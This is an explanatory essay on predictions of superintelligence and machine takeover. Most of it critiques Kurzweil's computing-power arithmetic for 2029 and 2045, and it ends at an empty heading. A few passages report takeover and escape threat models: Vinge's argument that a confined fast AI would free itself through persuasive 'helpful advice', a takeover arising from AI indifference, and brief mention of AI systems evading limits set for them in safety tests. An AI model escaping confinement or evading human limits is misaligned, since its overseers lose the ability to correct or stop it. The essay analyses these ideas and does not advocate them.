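# When machines might surpass human intelligence and take control: the forecasts of Kurzweil and Mainzer and their critics

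## What superintelligence, singularity and machine takeover mean

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built one. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued over whether people could build such a machine, how soon, and whether they would still be in charge afterwards. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045. Klaus Mainzer, a German philosopher of science, put the question "When do machines take over?" on the cover of a book and approaches it through the theory of what computers can and cannot compute.

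### Matching people, surpassing them, escaping them

Forecasts about AI often conflate three events, which are the arrival of human-level AI, superintelligence and loss of control. Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do almost any mental task a person can. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter.

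Chess is a small example of how machines can surpass people at a task without taking control. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so 1997 is a fair date for machines matching people at chess. Programs kept improving, and today no human player has a realistic chance against a good one, but people still decide when the programs start and stop. Correctly forecasting the 1997 date would not have helped anyone predict when, or whether, people would lose control of chess programs.

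With general intelligence, the gaps could be shorter and the order could change. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. It might design a better successor within months, leading to superintelligence in 2031, while its owners keep a working off switch for decades. Or progress might stall at roughly the human level, but companies and governments might hand so much work to millions of copies that by 2040 no one could turn them off without also stopping the banks and the power supply. People would then have lost control to machines no smarter than themselves.

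Matching human intelligence is also hard to separate from surpassing it, because machines' abilities are uneven. Kurzweil's criterion for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanging text messages has to tell a machine from a person. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he points out that a program would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since instantly solving any mathematics problem would reveal that it was a machine. He concludes that an AI at that level would already be far ahead of the best humans in most fields. If "human level" means that a machine matches people even in its weakest skill, it will have surpassed them in its strongest skills long before. A forecaster who uses a looser criterion can therefore give a date years earlier while expecting the same technical progress.

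A takeover is one form of loss of control, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. Machines could do this without resenting anyone. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered indifference the more plausible danger, because human survival takes scarce resources and AIs may have other uses for them. Displacement is a broader term for people losing their role as workers, decision-makers or the leading species, whether by force or by gradual handover. If machines did all the paid work in a country but parliament could still have them shut down, people would have been displaced without losing control.

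### Turing, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1936 worked out what a digital computer can compute, raised the prospect of machine takeover in a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. Turing discussed intellectuals' fear of losing their jobs to machines, then predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He compared this outcome to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler had already written about the subject in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter that, as Taylor and Dorin recount, he published under a pseudonym in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Turing gave no date for the takeover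 and, beyond the word "therefore", little argument that cleverer machines would end up in charge.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965), who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement. The argument also assumes, though the definition does not imply it, that each improvement does not make the next so much harder to find that the process stops. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which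 researchers can explore with growth models.

Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written more bluntly that the outcome could range from utopia to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problems people gave them. The important thing, he wrote there, was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but that forecast failed.

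Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the mechanism and the calendar together in an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, announced that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four routes:

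- computers that become superhumanly intelligent themselves;
- large networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge's confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of the four routes depend on. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, but he gave a wider range in the body of the essay. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

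Vinge expected a sharp break by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight.

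Vinge had little hope that people could control superintelligent machines. He thought laws against building them would fail because every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Physical confinement would also fail, because a machine thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. If he was wrong about the singularity, he expected that no machine would ever wake up and that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

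### How "singularity" changed its meaning

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when its formula divides by zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. People have applied it to history since at least the time of the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam remembered him talking about the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quotes the remark but thinks von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. He saw it above all as a limit on foresight, a point where existing models of the world must be discarded because something more intelligent than their makers is steering events.

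Kurzweil kept the word "singularity" but uses it to mean the merging of people with AI. He predicts that nanotechnology will connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and that the combined mind will be millions of times more powerful by 2045. He calls the term a metaphor and denies that growth will become infinite. He says we cannot grasp the change with our present intelligence, but will "enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". Vinge had also considered merging as one of his routes and had hoped it would be the safer one, but by the end of his essay he was no longer sure.

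Kurzweil expects AI to become an extension of its users, not a separate party that could take control from them, so quoting his date of 2045 as the year the machines take over misreads it. He does allow that the transition could go wrong, and that human survival would then be in question. Vinge's date, by contrast, is for the creation of minds that would push people aside.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in a short essay (Yudkowsky, 2007): accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil; the event horizon, beyond which nobody can predict, which was Vinge's idea; and the intelligence explosion, which came from Good and which Yudkowsky favoured. The modest versions of the three support each other, but the strong versions contradict each other. Someone who extends today's smooth curves past the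 arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the research.

The conflict is visible in Kurzweil's own two dates, 2029 and 2045. He expects self-improving AI in the 2030s. If self-improvement sets off an intelligence explosion, as Good argued, 2045 looks late. If Vinge was right about the limits of foresight, nobody in 2024 could say anything useful about 2045. Kurzweil's forecast requires improvement to be fast enough to transform the mind but regular enough to plot on a chart, which is possible only under rather specific conditions.

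Academic usage has moved back towards Good's. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will learn to improve their own intelligence, and that this growth will accelerate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. That point would mark a break in history, and the human future would depend largely on how people and machines interact.

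### Kurzweil and Mainzer

Kurzweil has worked in AI for more than sixty years. He is known for inventions in text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis, holds the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation, and works at Google as a principal researcher and "AI Visionary". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set out the case for a singularity in 2045, and in 2024 he declared both dates on schedule. He uses the rate at which information technology improves to estimate when it will reach the level of the human mind and when it will carry people beyond their biology. He bases his estimates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

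Mainzer, born in 1947, has a background in the foundations of mathematics. He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Münster, held chairs at Konstanz and Augsburg, and moved in 2008 to the Technical University of Munich, where his profile describes him as a researcher of complex systems, algorithms and AI. He is also president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts. *Thinking in Complexity* (1994) treats matter, mind and society as complex systems. His most relevant book here is *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* (2016), which reached a third edition in August 2026. In it he asks whether AI will supersede human beings, and he is wary of the belief in Silicon Valley that people can predict when this will happen. He argues that even a superintelligence would remain subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics, which faster computers do not change.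 He wants AI to prove itself as a service in society, which is close to what Good asked for in 1959.

Mainzer's definition of intelligence makes it harder to put a date on machines surpassing humans. He calls a system intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently, and grades it by its independence, the complexity of the problem and the efficiency of the method, not by comparison with people. A stick insect, a self-driving car and a factory all have some degree of intelligence, and technology overtook humans long ago in some respects, such as memory capacity. On this view, there is no single "human level" for machines to reach in 2029 or any other year. That seems right as a description of how abilities are spread out, but it leaves open when machines could do enough of what people do to replace them, a question Kurzweil's cruder criterion at least addresses.

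### What evidence could settle

Vinge and Kurzweil rely most on trends in computing as evidence. At best, a trend gives the year when a certain amount of computation becomes affordable. To turn that into a date for human-level AI, someone must also know how much computation such an AI needs and have the software to use it. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) would not solve. A theoretical proof that no digital computer can do a certain thing would hold in every year, so it could rule out a forecast that machines will catch up with people, provided people can do that thing. It could not help anyone choose between 2029 and 2060. Growth equations for self-improving AI can be used to work out how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, if their assumptions hold.

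Tests that set machines and people the same tasks are the most direct evidence on whether machines have caught up. A good test can establish that a machine had surpassed people on those tasks by a certain date, but people usually dispute how much of human ability the tasks leave out. Surveys of AI researchers show what people who know the field expect and how widely they disagree, but even a shared expectation may be wrong. Past forecasts, including Good's failed one, offer a check on those expectations. A long enough record could show whether forecasters tend to predict too early or too late, and by how much, provided past errors resemble present ones.

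Unlike this evidence, incidents and safety tests in which AI systems have evaded limits that people set for them bear directly on control. One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires many more cases under realistic conditions. A failure that engineers can notice and repair is also less serious than one that they cannot.

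## Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil bases both dates on one chart. It shows how many computations per second (cps) a dollar bought, adjusted for inflation, on the most cost-effective machines from 1939 to 2023. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so growth by a fixed percentage each year appears as a straight line, and the machines lie close to such a line. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the first point at 0.000007 cps per dollar and the latest at 135 billion.

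His explanation for the line is the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance makes the next one easier. In the simplest mathematical version, the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached:

dP/dt = kP

Here P is price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, and k is a constant. P grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. The feedback does not fix the value of k. Better design tools raise it, while the growing difficulty of each new generation of chips lowers it. A straight line means that these effects have roughly cancelled for more than eighty years. The law summarises a regularity in the record, so how far to trust it after 2023 depends on why the regularity held.

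Kurzweil sees Moore's law as one episode in this history. The earliest machines on the chart used relays, and rough estimates for electromechanical calculators extend the line back to the 1880s. He expects the trend to outlast the transistor because it began earlier. He also places the trend in a six-epoch history of the universe. In this account, evolution added about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while digital computing now doubles its price-performance about every sixteen months. His dates depend heavily on this doubling time but not on the epochs.

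### The calculation of 2005

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed the argument of *The Singularity Is Near* with page references in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. With the multiplications written out, it runs as follows:

1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ cps. Rounding the world's population up to 10¹⁰ gives 10²⁶ cps for all living brains together.
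2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
3. The world will by then spend $10¹² a year on computation, up from a little over $10¹¹ in 2005.
4. A sum of $10¹² is a billion times $1,000, so each year's spending will add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, or about one humanity's worth.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. The same spending will then add 10³⁵ cps a year, a billion times the capacity of all living brains.

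Kurzweil thought machines would use their computing power better than brains do, because machines are more accurate and can run at peak capacity all the time. He still placed the singularity later than the early 2030s, because he judged that adding as much computing power as all human brains combined each year would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He thought that adding a billion times that amount each year would.

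The 2029 date corresponds to a slightly earlier point on the same line. If $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, then about four years earlier it buys a tenth of that, which is one brain's worth. Kurzweil granted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but he expected the software to be ready by then too, so that a computer could pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen doubted that software and brain science would be ready even by 2045. AI Impacts summarised his argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*.

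When computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in estimating the brain's capacity has a fairly small effect on the date when hardware matches it. If the brain performs a hundred times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, computers would need between six and seven extra doublings to match it. At sixteen months per doubling, that would delay the date by about nine years, from 2029 to 2038.

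A thousand dollars is roughly the price of a home computer, so Kurzweil's chart shows when brain-scale computing becomes an ordinary purchase. If hardware was all it lacked, a company could have built human-level AI years earlier. David Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, gives the 2005 figure as 12 million cps per dollar. At that price, 10¹⁶ cps cost about $830 million, which a government could have paid. At 135 billion cps per dollar, it cost about $74,000. Kurzweil mentions a Google cloud system that could carry out 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023, which is 2,600 times his 2005 estimate for a human brain.

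### Thirty doublings in thirteen years

The weak point in Kurzweil's extrapolation is the step from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for the same $1,000. That is a factor of a billion, or about thirty doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, Kurzweil allows thirteen years, until 2045, or about five months per doubling. At one doubling every sixteen months, the same increase would take forty years and end in 2072.

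Getting from 12 billion cps per $1,000 in 2005 to 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000 in 2031 takes 23 doublings in 26 years, or one about every fourteen months. That was optimistic, but not far from what happened. After 2031, the pace has to almost triple.

In 2005 Kurzweil said that the exponential growth of computing was itself speeding up, so the doubling time would keep shrinking. His later figures show a slight acceleration. They imply that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every nineteen or twenty months between 1939 and 2005. Kurzweil reports that it has grown about 11,200-fold since then, which over eighteen years implies a doubling every sixteen months. That change is far too small to suggest a doubling time of five months by the 2030s.

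In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that the line was "absolutely straight" on a logarithmic graph, and that computing had improved by the same exponential step every year for 81 years. A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time. If he is taken literally, he has given up the acceleration that the 2005 calculation needs to reach its last step by 2045.

If the 2023 figure of 135 billion cps per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ cps in about 2036, a few years later than Kurzweil expected. In 2045 it will buy a little over 10¹⁹ cps. The calculation requires 10²⁶, about eight million times as much.

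Kurzweil's numbers are inconsistent. In the radio interview he also said that the cloud's speed for the same money doubles every year, rather than every sixteen months as in his book. Honigmann gives the current figure as 48 billion cps per dollar, not 135 billion, which would put the doubling time since 2005 at about nineteen months. Kurzweil speaks of a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939, but dividing the two figures he gave on the radio yields about 19 quadrillion. Over 85 years, this discrepancy changes the average doubling time by less than a month. None of these figures gives a doubling time close to five months.

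### Computation per dollar and computation in total

Other measurements of price-performance show slower growth than Kurzweil's. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for the research group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. It found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and about every two years for the models that AI researchers commonly used. Part of the difference probably comes from what is being measured. Kurzweil plots the record-holders, and recent AI chips gain much of their speed by working with shorter, less precise numbers, a gain that comparisons at fixed precision leave out.

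Much faster growth rates also circulate, but they measure total computing power sold rather than computing power per dollar. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This total rises when chips improve or when customers buy more of them. If computation per dollar grows 1.4- to 1.7-fold a year, a range that covers both Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate for AI processors and Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time, then spending on chips must be growing by roughly a half to three quarters each year.

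Spending cannot keep growing by half each year for long. At that rate, a $1 trillion market would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, in about eleven years. Kurzweil's calculation holds spending at $1 trillion from the early 2030s onward, so the whole billionfold gain has to come from price-performance. The nine-month figure includes a temporary boom in purchases, so it does not confirm that he is on schedule.

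Honigmann's review gives a still faster rate, citing Epoch AI for the claim that AI improves just over fourfold a year. That would be a doubling every six months, almost fast enough for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast. The fourfold figure closely matches Epoch's estimates of how fast developers have increased the computation they use to train leading models, which they have done largely by spending more and training for longer.

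| Doubling time | What doubles at this rate | Time for a billionfold gain | End date, starting in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Computation per dollar, if the 2005 calculation is to reach 2045 | 13 years | 2045 |
| 9 months | Total computing power of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 22 years | 2054 |
| 12 months | Computation per dollar, from Kurzweil's remark to Science Friday | 30 years | 2062 |
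| 16 months | Computation per dollar, from the 2024 book by Kurzweil | 40 years | 2072 |
| 30 months | Computation per dollar on graphics processors (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu) | 75 years | 2107 |

Better software could close part of the gap. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the overall gain is "hardware times software", since an improved program gets more out of the same chip. With hardware doubling every sixteen months, software efficiency would have to double about every eight months for the combined gain to double every five months. That seems plausible for a few years, but over thirteen years it would mean a gain of more than a millionfold from software alone. Counting software gains would also change the meaning of the forecast, because the 2005 calculation compares raw computations in brains and machines and does not include how well either uses them.

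### Why a billion?

Even if the hardware arrived on time, it would be unclear, according to AI Impacts, why the singularity should occur when yearly production of computing power reaches a billion times the capacity of all human brains, rather than in the early 2030s, when it first equals that capacity. The billionfold level might serve as an upper bound, by which something drastic should surely have happened, but it looks arbitrary as a prediction of when the singularity will occur.

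The date depends heavily on this choice, and nothing in the argument favours a billion over a thousand, or over ten. With sixteen-month doublings and a start in 2032, production reaches a thousand times humanity's capacity in about 2045, a million times in about 2059 and a billion times in 2072. Kurzweil could therefore have kept both his year and the observed growth rate by setting the threshold at a thousand times humanity's capacity.

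AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil compares the computing power made in one year with the total capacity of all brains, when he should count all the computers in use. This is a mistake, but correcting it would bring the date forward by less than two years, even if no computer ever wore out. If production doubles every sixteen months, each year's output is about 1.7 times the previous year's, and everything ever made adds up to roughly two and a half times the latest year's output.

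A more serious difficulty is that computing power is not a measure of intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold". But on many tasks, performance grows more slowly than computation. In weather forecasting, each further day of useful prediction takes several times more computation than the last, so exponential growth in hardware has brought roughly linear progress. If general intelligence works the same way, a billionfold increase in computation, or about thirty doublings, would bring about thirty improvements of similar size. Those improvements could still take machines far beyond human intelligence, but they would not make anyone a billion times more intelligent in any measurable sense.

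### What Kurzweil has kept and changed

The 2024 book keeps both dates but defines 2045 by a smaller expansion. Kurzweil now expects the non-biological parts of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts in the 2030s and millions of times by 2045, rather than the earlier billion.

The new figure fits the chart much better. At sixteen months per doubling, a dollar in 2045 buys a little over 10¹⁶ cps, enough for one brain by the 2005 estimate. Extending one person's mind a millionfold would then take about $800,000 of hardware, which some people could afford and others could share. A billionfold extension would take $800 million. The merger also depends on brain interfaces that do not yet exist, and a price trend in computing is little help in predicting when they will.

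Kurzweil still forecasts human-level machines for 2029, but he has changed his estimate of the computing power they need. He told Science Friday that matching human abilities would take "about a trillion calculations per second". Taken literally, that is one ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁶ cps he estimated in 2005, and it would have cost about $7 in 2024. He more likely meant a trillion per dollar, since his chart measures calculations per second per dollar. The 2024 figure was 135 billion, so reaching a trillion takes three doublings, or about four years at sixteen months each, which falls just before 2029. On this reading the forecast is on track, but it omits how many dollars' worth of hardware a human-level machine would need.

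In the same interview, Kurzweil said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change his prediction and was "sticking with" 2045. His most recent statement, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), contains no dates. He says that because people made AI, it is a way of "expanding who we are", and that this expansion will continue exponentially until people can consider things that were impossible for them even a year ago. Fortune's editors list him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company.

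### Whether the curve will flatten

No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. Growth that begins exponentially usually turns into an S-curve, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off near a ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis has pressed this point against Kurzweil. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make it too, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where they observe that other technologies have followed S-curves. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

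dP/dt = kP(1 − P/L)

It differs from the earlier equation only in the last factor, where L is the ceiling. While P is far below L, that factor is almost exactly one and the two curves are almost indistinguishable. Growth is only a tenth of one per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling when P is ten doublings below L, and only an eighth slower at three doublings below. Growth therefore looks almost exponential until shortly before it flattens. We can infer little from Kurzweil's straight line, however long, about whether thirty more doublings are available. For the same reason, his critics cannot use it as evidence that a ceiling is close.

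Physical limits must eventually end the exponential growth of computing power. The amount of information processing depends on the matter and energy within reach, and even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain access to matter only as the cube of time, which exponential growth soon overtakes. Kurzweil accepts that limits exist, but he told Science Friday that engineers are "very, very far" from the ultimate density of computation, which his book works out for matter he calls "computronium". Asked about electricity, he replied that the Earth receives 10,000 times more sunlight than people need for all their energy. The general objection does not establish when growth will end, so to rule out 2045 on these grounds, a critic would have to show that the limit is below 10²⁶ cps per $1,000.

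Critics have tried to predict when particular technologies would reach their limits, with mixed results. The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* on the blog Crooked Timber in *Singularity draft review* (2005) and republished the piece in *Singularity review repost* (2012). He pointed out that if the trend continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within fifteen years, and that the industry had plans for only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. He also reported the counterargument that, as Gordon Moore had noted, the industry never planned further ahead than that. By Kurzweil's count, the gain per dollar since then has been 11,200-fold, so the planned generations were a poor guide to the limit.

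Kurzweil's main reply to the S-curve objection is that computing advances through a series of S-curves. When one technology can't be improved much further, another replaces it, as integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, and he expects this to happen again when transistors reach their physical limits. A comment by the computer designer John Mashey under the 2012 reprint shows how this can work. Chips' clock rate, the number of cycles they run per second, had reached about 3 gigahertz by 2002. Doubling every two years would have taken it to nearly 100 gigahertz by 2012, but heat and wiring delays kept it almost flat. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. Most software was hard to adapt to this, but it suited graphics, in which thousands of small calculations can run at the same time, very well. It also suited neural networks, and graphics processors became the standard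 hardware for AI.

The price of computation kept falling even after one component of the trend flattened, on schedule and for physical reasons, which supports Kurzweil's argument. But the argument still generalises from a handful of successions, in each of which someone had to invent the new technology before the old one reached its limits, and the 2024 book relies on successors that are still unproven. The 2005 calculation also requires the next technologies to improve about three times as fast as earlier ones, which have kept the trend line roughly straight.

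An earlier extrapolation, based on a similar feedback loop, failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen from the data. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes equations by the scientist Heinz von Foerster in which a larger population produced more technology, and more technology supported a larger population. They gave a hyperbolic curve, steeper than any exponential, that reached infinity in 2026. The curve broke in the 1960s, when population growth slowed because people had fewer children even as they grew richer, not because food or space ran short. More technology no longer led to more people. Kurzweil's curve is safer in one respect, since it never reaches infinity and so does not have to break by any given year. But it too depends on human decisions, in this case those of companies to keep investing in better chips.

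### Quiggin's objection from economics

Quiggin's second objection applies even if the hardware trend continues. The singularity is supposed to transform human life, but in 2005 he saw rapid progress only in the narrow sector of computing. Elsewhere, he thought, technical change had become very slow. A haircut or a restaurant meal took as much labour as it had a century earlier, and Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation before. His review copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day.

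According to Quiggin, cheaper computing could affect such an economy in two ways. Computers might go on doing much the same things, faster and at almost no cost. Their contribution to growth would then dwindle to nothing, because they would account for hardly any of what people spend. Alternatively, digital methods might spread to one industry after another, and each would begin to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, as broadband replaced slow modems. Growth of 70 per cent a year means doubling about every sixteen months, which is Kurzweil's own rate. If most of the economy made the same jump, Quiggin thought, a few years of such growth would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even if the result was not quite a singularity.

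Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price is p, total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). If ε = 1, spending stays the same however far the price falls. When the price falls as much as Kurzweil predicts, small differences in elasticity have large effects on spending. After a billionfold fall, an elasticity of 0.9 shrinks spending to about an eighth, and an elasticity of 1.1 multiplies it by about eight. Kurzweil's calculation assumes that the world keeps spending $10¹² a year through the 2040s, and so relies on an assumption about elasticity that he did not defend.

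Quiggin called this situation a knife-edge because growth stays moderate and steady only if the elasticity stays very close to one. He thought it might stay there if most problems eventually resemble weather forecasting, because extra computation would then stop being worth much more than it costs. In 2005 he put the elasticity a little above one and called the singularity science fiction for the time being. He did not rule out a great acceleration, though, and thought that even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

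The economist J. W. Mason, commenting on the 2012 reprint, thought later evidence supported the less exciting view. At current prices, the stock of computers in the United States was worth only 3 per cent more in 2011 than in 2001, while the official index of its quantity had risen 133 per cent, so almost all of the increase was an estimate of improved quality. Mason added that this quality adjustment pushes the measured elasticity towards one whatever buyers do. If people spend the same amount each year on machines that statisticians count as 10 per cent better, the statistics show the price of computing falling and purchases rising in exact proportion.

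The AI boom has changed this picture. If computation per dollar on AI chips grows at Kurzweil's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, while the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, the implied elasticity is roughly 1.8, though this figure is crude. Mason's warning that measured elasticities run high for a new product applies strongly here, because companies are buying these chips for things that no chip could do a few years ago, and many would have bought them even if the price had not fallen. Still, spending on computation is now rising rapidly as its price falls, which was not happening in 2012.

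Quiggin published his review again in October 2026, as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after noticing that it already contained the analysis he wanted for the current debate over AI and economic growth. His subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is always twenty years away.

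## Whether software and brain science keep pace with hardware

In *The Singularity*, a piece on the website Edge, Kurzweil called the software part of his forecast more controversial than the hardware part. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region processes information and then writing programs that do the same.

### Reading the program off the brain

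As AI Impacts reconstructs it, Kurzweil's argument starts from his 2005 claim that the overall resolution of brain-scanning tools in space and time was doubling every year, and that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast. Researchers were quick to turn such data into working models, so he expected understanding of the brain to grow exponentially too. If the data doubled every year from 2005 to 2029, it would grow by a factor of about 17 million.

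Kurzweil could cite existing models of neurons. At the University of California at San Diego, researchers had connected electronic neurons to living neurons from spiny lobsters, and the hybrid network settled into the same kind of firing pattern as an all-living one. He also emphasized the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons but uses only a few cell types and repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. Someone who understood the pattern would not need to copy every instance of it.

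The step from data to understanding is the weak one. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil describes software as developing "fast" in some sense, but never measures its progress in years or compares it with that of hardware. Suppose that each deeper level of understanding takes ten times as much data as the level before. If data doubled every year, a new level would be reached every 3.3 years, so progress would be steady but would not accelerate. The finishing date would depend on the number of levels, which nobody knows.

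The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott challenged Kurzweil's case in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. A critique of this kind can show that Kurzweil has not given good enough reason to expect success, but not that AI will fail or even be late, because researchers might succeed by a route he never defended. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general-purpose AI himself, responded to both Kurzweil and McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He was interested in self-modifying software and in machines that acquire language in virtual worlds, neither of which requires a complete science of the brain.

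### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

The best-known dispute over the software took place in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Paul Allen, who had founded a brain research institute in Seattle, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, wrote that a singularity might happen one day. But in the excerpts that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, they argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. Smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and science was "just scraping the surface" of that understanding.

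AI Impacts identifies three possible ways of getting the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that the first faces a "complexity brake", because each advance in understanding the brain tends to reveal a more complicated level underneath. They added that brain science moves in irregular jumps, such as the discovery that the adult brain can rewire itself, and they saw no sign that it was advancing exponentially.

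They argued that a scan would not be enough to duplicate a brain, because it shows the brain's structure and simulating it also requires knowing how its parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared this with flight, since a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies. They also thought that AI research aimed at building intelligence from scratch was far from its goal, was not speeding up, and would meet the same brake.

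Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from huge numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can say where one gas particle will go, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought the same was true of research projects. The comparison suits the price of computing, which thousands of engineers lower through small, roughly interchangeable contributions, but it suits brain science less well if progress there depends on a few large discoveries that cannot replace one another.

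In his next book, *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil attributed Allen's doubts to "scientist's pessimism". Big Think quotes him as saying that the eyes of scientists struggling with the next generation of a technology glaze over when someone describes the tenth. That may well be true of scientists, but it is no reason to think the tenth generation of brain science will arrive by 2029.

AI Impacts concludes that neither side had the measurements to settle the matter. Allen and Greaves said progress was slow and there was a long way to go, but that alone does not mean researchers will miss a particular date. People with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves.

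### How much design a genome can hold

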